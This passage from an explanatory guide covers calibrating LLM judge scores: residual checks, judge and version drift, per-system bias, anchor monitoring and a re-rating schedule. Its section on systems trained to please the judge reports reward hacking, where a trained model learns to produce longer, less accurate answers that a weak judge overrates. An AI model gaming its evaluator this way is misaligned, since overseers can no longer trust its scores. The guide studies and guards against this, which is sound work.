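(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.85²/0.2² ≈ 140 ratings

The smallest reliably detectable shift is 0.34 with 50 ratings and 0.17 with 200. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 ratings per system.

Passing the check with only 50 ratings is therefore weak evidence. If the residuals averaged −0.10, the interval would run from −0.34 to 0.14, which includes zero but also errors that might matter. It is safer to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable, and to reuse the map only if the whole interval is within that limit.

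A failed check doesn't prove that anything has changed, because the original map could have been wrong from the start. Its average came from only 100 ratings, so it has a standard error of about 0.085. Including that uncertainty widens the interval to between −0.69 and −0.11, which still excludes zero, so sampling error in the calibration set is an unlikely explanation here.

If the check fails, the best response is to fit a new map to ratings of the new version. In the meantime, the team could subtract 0.40 from the calibrated average, which amounts to prediction-powered inference with the old map. This corrects only the average, and its margin of error is only slightly smaller than that of the 50 human ratings alone (0.24 compared with about 0.28).

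### Same judge, different outputs

A calibration map can fail even if the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with people because the cases it scores have changed, for example when users start behaving differently.

A new kind of task is the most obvious cause. In the earlier example of summaries and emails, a map fitted to summaries would make email scores 1.4 points too high on average.

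A change in overall quality is easier to miss. As in the earlier example of a shrinking gap, a map fitted to a noisy judge's scores pulls them towards the average of the calibration set. If that average is 3 and the map is a line with a slope of 0.5, a new system that averages 4 from both people and the judge gets a calibrated average of only 3.5.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on choices between pairs of answers. The true win rate was about 51%. When they fitted the map to a calibration set with a win rate of 30%, the estimate was 14 percentage points too low. With a win rate of 70%, it was 14 points too high. The Rogan–Gladen formula stayed within one point of the true rate because it uses the judge's error rates for each true outcome, which don't depend on how common the outcomes are. But when the calibration set's win rate matched the true one, the formula's typical error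 was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for the map.

### Two systems with the same raw scores

A calibration map gives every 4 the same value, whichever system produced the output. If the judge overrates one system's style, the map can't lower that system's 4s without lowering every other system's 4s too. In this invented example, a judge scores 100 brief answers from one system and 100 long answers from another, and the map is fitted to all 200.

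| | Brief answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the judge scored 3 | 60, average human rating 3.4 | 40, average human rating 2.6 |
| Outputs the judge scored 4 | 40, average human rating 4.1 | 60, average human rating 3.5 |
| Average raw score | 3.40 | 3.60 |
| Average calibrated score | 3.34 | 3.48 |
| Average human rating | 3.68 | 3.14 |

The map turns 3s into 3.08 and 4s into 3.74. People clearly prefer the system with brief answers, but its average calibrated score is lower. Any other map that rises with the score would have the same problem. The system with long answers has 20 percentage points more 4s, so its calibrated average will always be higher by 0.2 times the difference between the calibrated values of a 3 and a 4.

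The residuals average zero over all 200 outputs, but +0.34 for the brief answers and −0.34 for the long ones. A check on the pooled outputs would pass despite these errors, so each system needs a separate check.

von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, found this in data from a 2023 translation competition. They studied XCOMET, a model trained to score translations, on 15 Chinese-to-English systems. Experts had deducted points for errors, so a perfect translation scored 0. The researchers fitted an isotonic map to all the systems together and one to each system separately. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an expert score of −5.2 for the best system and −10.2 for the worst.

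The shared map reversed the top two systems. Experts gave them −2.10 and −2.31, but their calibrated averages were −2.92 and −2.80. It also overrated the worst system by 2.0 points, which moved it from 15th place to 12th. The metric may not have favoured any system's style, though. A noisy metric that treated all systems alike would also underrate the best system and overrate the worst, for the reason given above. In either case, the shared map is wrong for both the best and the worst system.

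Separate maps solve the problem if the team can afford ratings for every system. If length is the cause, Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage map may be enough. In the example, it could convert a 4 to about 3.5 for a long answer and about 4.1 for a brief one. This works only if the calibration set contains both long and brief answers, and it won't correct a bias towards something else, such as flattery.

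### The Causal Judge Evaluation experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tested reuse with their framework, Causal Judge Evaluation, on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each answered by five systems. They used answers from one system, Llama 3.3 70B with standard instructions, to fit the map. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system set up to give confusing, low-quality answers.

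The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the reference ratings came from GPT-5, not from people. The experiment therefore shows how well calibration can make a cheap model's scores match an expensive model's. It can't reveal mistakes that the two models share.

The table shows averages over many sample sizes and shares of rated outputs. The typical error is on a 0-to-1 scale and excludes the unhelpful system.

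| Method | Pairs of systems in the right order | Typical error of a system's average |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Isotonic map | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Two-stage map with length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

The isotonic map removed nearly three-quarters of the error in the averages but hardly improved the ranking. Adding length improved the ranking more but made the averages slightly less accurate.

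The 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true average. For calibrated scores, intervals computed as if the calibration map were exact contained it 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the sample. Coverage rose to about 95% when the researchers refitted the map in each bootstrap draw and added the average residual from outputs left out of the fit.

They then ran the residual check on the other four systems. They used a stricter threshold because four checks at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Three systems passed. The unhelpful one failed, with an average residual of −0.31, equivalent to 1.24 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting an average for a system that fails, but they consider the ranking still valid in this case.

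This was an easy test, since anyone who read a few of the unhelpful answers would have noticed the problem. A separate experiment on programming tasks provides a subtler example. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, the residuals averaged −0.065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which suggests that it overrated the code.

The framework ordered 99% of pairs correctly with 5,000 prompts when GPT-5 rated 5% of one system's answers. That cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 rate every answer. The saving would be smaller with human raters, because checking the map also takes ratings. The map needed about 250 ratings, and checking it on the other four systems with 50 ratings each would add 200. The separate check of each system that Fiedler recommends also reduces the saving.

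### A new judge version or an edited rubric

A change of judge is the easiest to handle because the human ratings stay valid. The new judge scores the outputs that people have already rated, and the team refits the calibration using the new scores.

Skipping this step is risky even for a minor upgrade. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. The shifts between versions are in standard deviations of the scores.

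| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, not significant | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter | not reported |

Newer judges were not consistently stricter or more lenient. Some of the turnover in the top 30% was variation between runs, but changing the version added 12, 35 and 14 percentage points of turnover for the first three judges.

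Comparing average scores misses more serious problems. The new Gemma was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. No calibration map can separate proposals that received the same score. GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.4 mainly in severity, and an isotonic map fitted on 48 proposals reduced their disagreement rate from 33% to 19% at a cutoff.

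Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 judge calls on a fixed set of examples before switching to a new judge. They advise against using the new judge if more than half of its scores are the same number. If the ranking of the examples changes more than it does between two runs of the same judge, they recommend rescoring everything or keeping the old version. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, calibration is enough. They set these thresholds after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers are only a starting point.

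Editing the judge's prompt can shift scores more than changing its model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested both changes on HelpSteer2's chatbot answers and on a set of summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the model but telling it to reserve the top score for flawless work lowered nearly all of them, by 0.04 to 0.15 for the answers and 0.10 to 0.23 for the summaries.

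If an edit affects only the judge's prompt, it is enough for the judge to rescore the outputs people have already rated. If the edit changes what a score of 3 means, people also have to rate those outputs again, because they used the old definition the first time.

A company can also update a hosted model without telling its users. Li's remedy is to have the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-rated outputs, called anchors. The anchors and their ratings never change, so if the judge's scores for them shift, the judge must have changed. If the scores for new outputs fall but those for the anchors don't, the cause is the system or its tasks.

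Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method, which accumulates evidence in a way that allows constant checking, had a false-alarm rate of 3%. But it needed many anchors. On the chatbot answers, it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs with 200 anchors, but in only four with 50 anchors that were rescored less often.

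### Comparable conversation scores from successive judges

Researchers who use different judges can't compare their results unless the scores are on the same scale. In September 2026, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues proposed in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* that every new judge first score the same 32 anchor conversations. These came from 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers, who had answered survey questions about how well each one went.

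They chose the anchors either at random or by trying 1,000 sets of 32 and keeping the one that worked best for the other judges. They tried only straight-line maps. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the judges' scores and the human scores on other conversations.

| Map | Random anchors | Chosen anchors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Constant | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Least-squares line | 0.77 | 0.58 |
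| Match the lowest and highest scores | 1.11 | 0.81 |
| Match the mean and standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Line that minimises the distance | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Choosing the anchors carefully helped most when there were few of them. With 128 anchors, the best line did equally well whether or not they were carefully chosen. Züfle and colleagues recommend matching the mean and standard deviation, which requires only a simple formula, although the last method came slightly closer.

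They then applied the maps to 200 calls in which people booked or changed flights with an AI system or a human agent. The average distance between the judges' scores for overall success fell from 1.44 to 0.29 with the recommended map and to 0.19 with the distance-minimising line.

This shows only that the judges' scores became more alike. The flight calls had no human ratings on the same scale, so the accuracy of the scores couldn't be checked. Part of the increase in agreement may also be automatic, because the human scores for the anchors have a standard deviation of only 0.094 on a 0-to-1 scale. The map therefore compresses the scores of any judge that spreads them more widely, which shrinks the gaps between judges.

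The judges also remained poor at telling good calls from bad ones, because a rising line can't change the order of their scores. When people chose which of two calls had handled the task better, they agreed with the majority 84.2% of the time. The best judge agreed with the majority 64.7% of the time, and always choosing the shorter call would have matched it 65.0% of the time.

### Systems trained to please the judge

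Reusing a calibration is riskiest when a developer has trained the system on the judge's scores, because that training pushes the system toward outputs the judge overrates. A calibration fitted before the training used data with few such outputs.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on yes/no criteria with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and rechecked the judge's verdicts with three frontier models. The judge's scores kept rising while the frontier models' scores levelled off. On medical questions, the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge but rejected by all three frontier models rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

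Even with the stronger judge, the answers didn't clearly improve. The frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and about 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Human raters might have disagreed with the frontier models.

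A constant correction can't fix this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias moves all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make true quality fall while the judge's scores rise. Training on calibrated scores wouldn't help much either, because a monotone calibration map never reverses the judge's ranking, and the outputs the judge overrates would still earn high rewards.

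Adjusting for length may not be enough. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training made answers four times as long, and cutting them by 42% didn't improve their scores on the physicians' criteria. Liu and colleagues had more success penalizing length during training. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the penalty reduced the share of answers that reached the 4,000-character limit from 42.9% to 0.2%, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. However, GPT-4o mini also graded HealthBench, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences.

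A team should therefore evaluate a trained system with a different judge and have people rate some of its outputs after each round of training.

### When to re-rate and refit

The schedule below is a suggestion based on these results, and no study has tested it as a whole.

| Event | Judge rescoring | New human ratings | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system, or a new version of one | None | 50 outputs, or 140 if a shift of 0.2 matters | Reuse it if the check passes, otherwise refit |
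| New judge, prompt wording or settings | All rated outputs | None at first | Refit |
| New meaning for a rubric level | All rated outputs | A full calibration set | Fit a new one |
| New kind of task | None | A full calibration set for that task | Fit a separate one |
| Training on the judge's scores | All rated outputs, with a different judge | At least 50 outputs after each round | Fit one for the different judge and check it each round |
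| No known change | The anchors, before each batch of scoring | 50 recent outputs every three months | Refit if either check fails |

The anchors can be the existing calibration set, so rescoring them requires only judge calls. Rescoring is also a sensitive test because the judge scores the same outputs each time. If the differences between the new and old scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 anchors are enough to detect a shift of 0.14 with 80% power.

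A team that runs quarterly checks at the usual 5% level has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over two years. It can use a stricter threshold, or respond to a first failure by collecting another 50 ratings before refitting. When a check passes, the team can add the new ratings to the calibration set and gradually drop the oldest ones, so that the calibration reflects current outputs.
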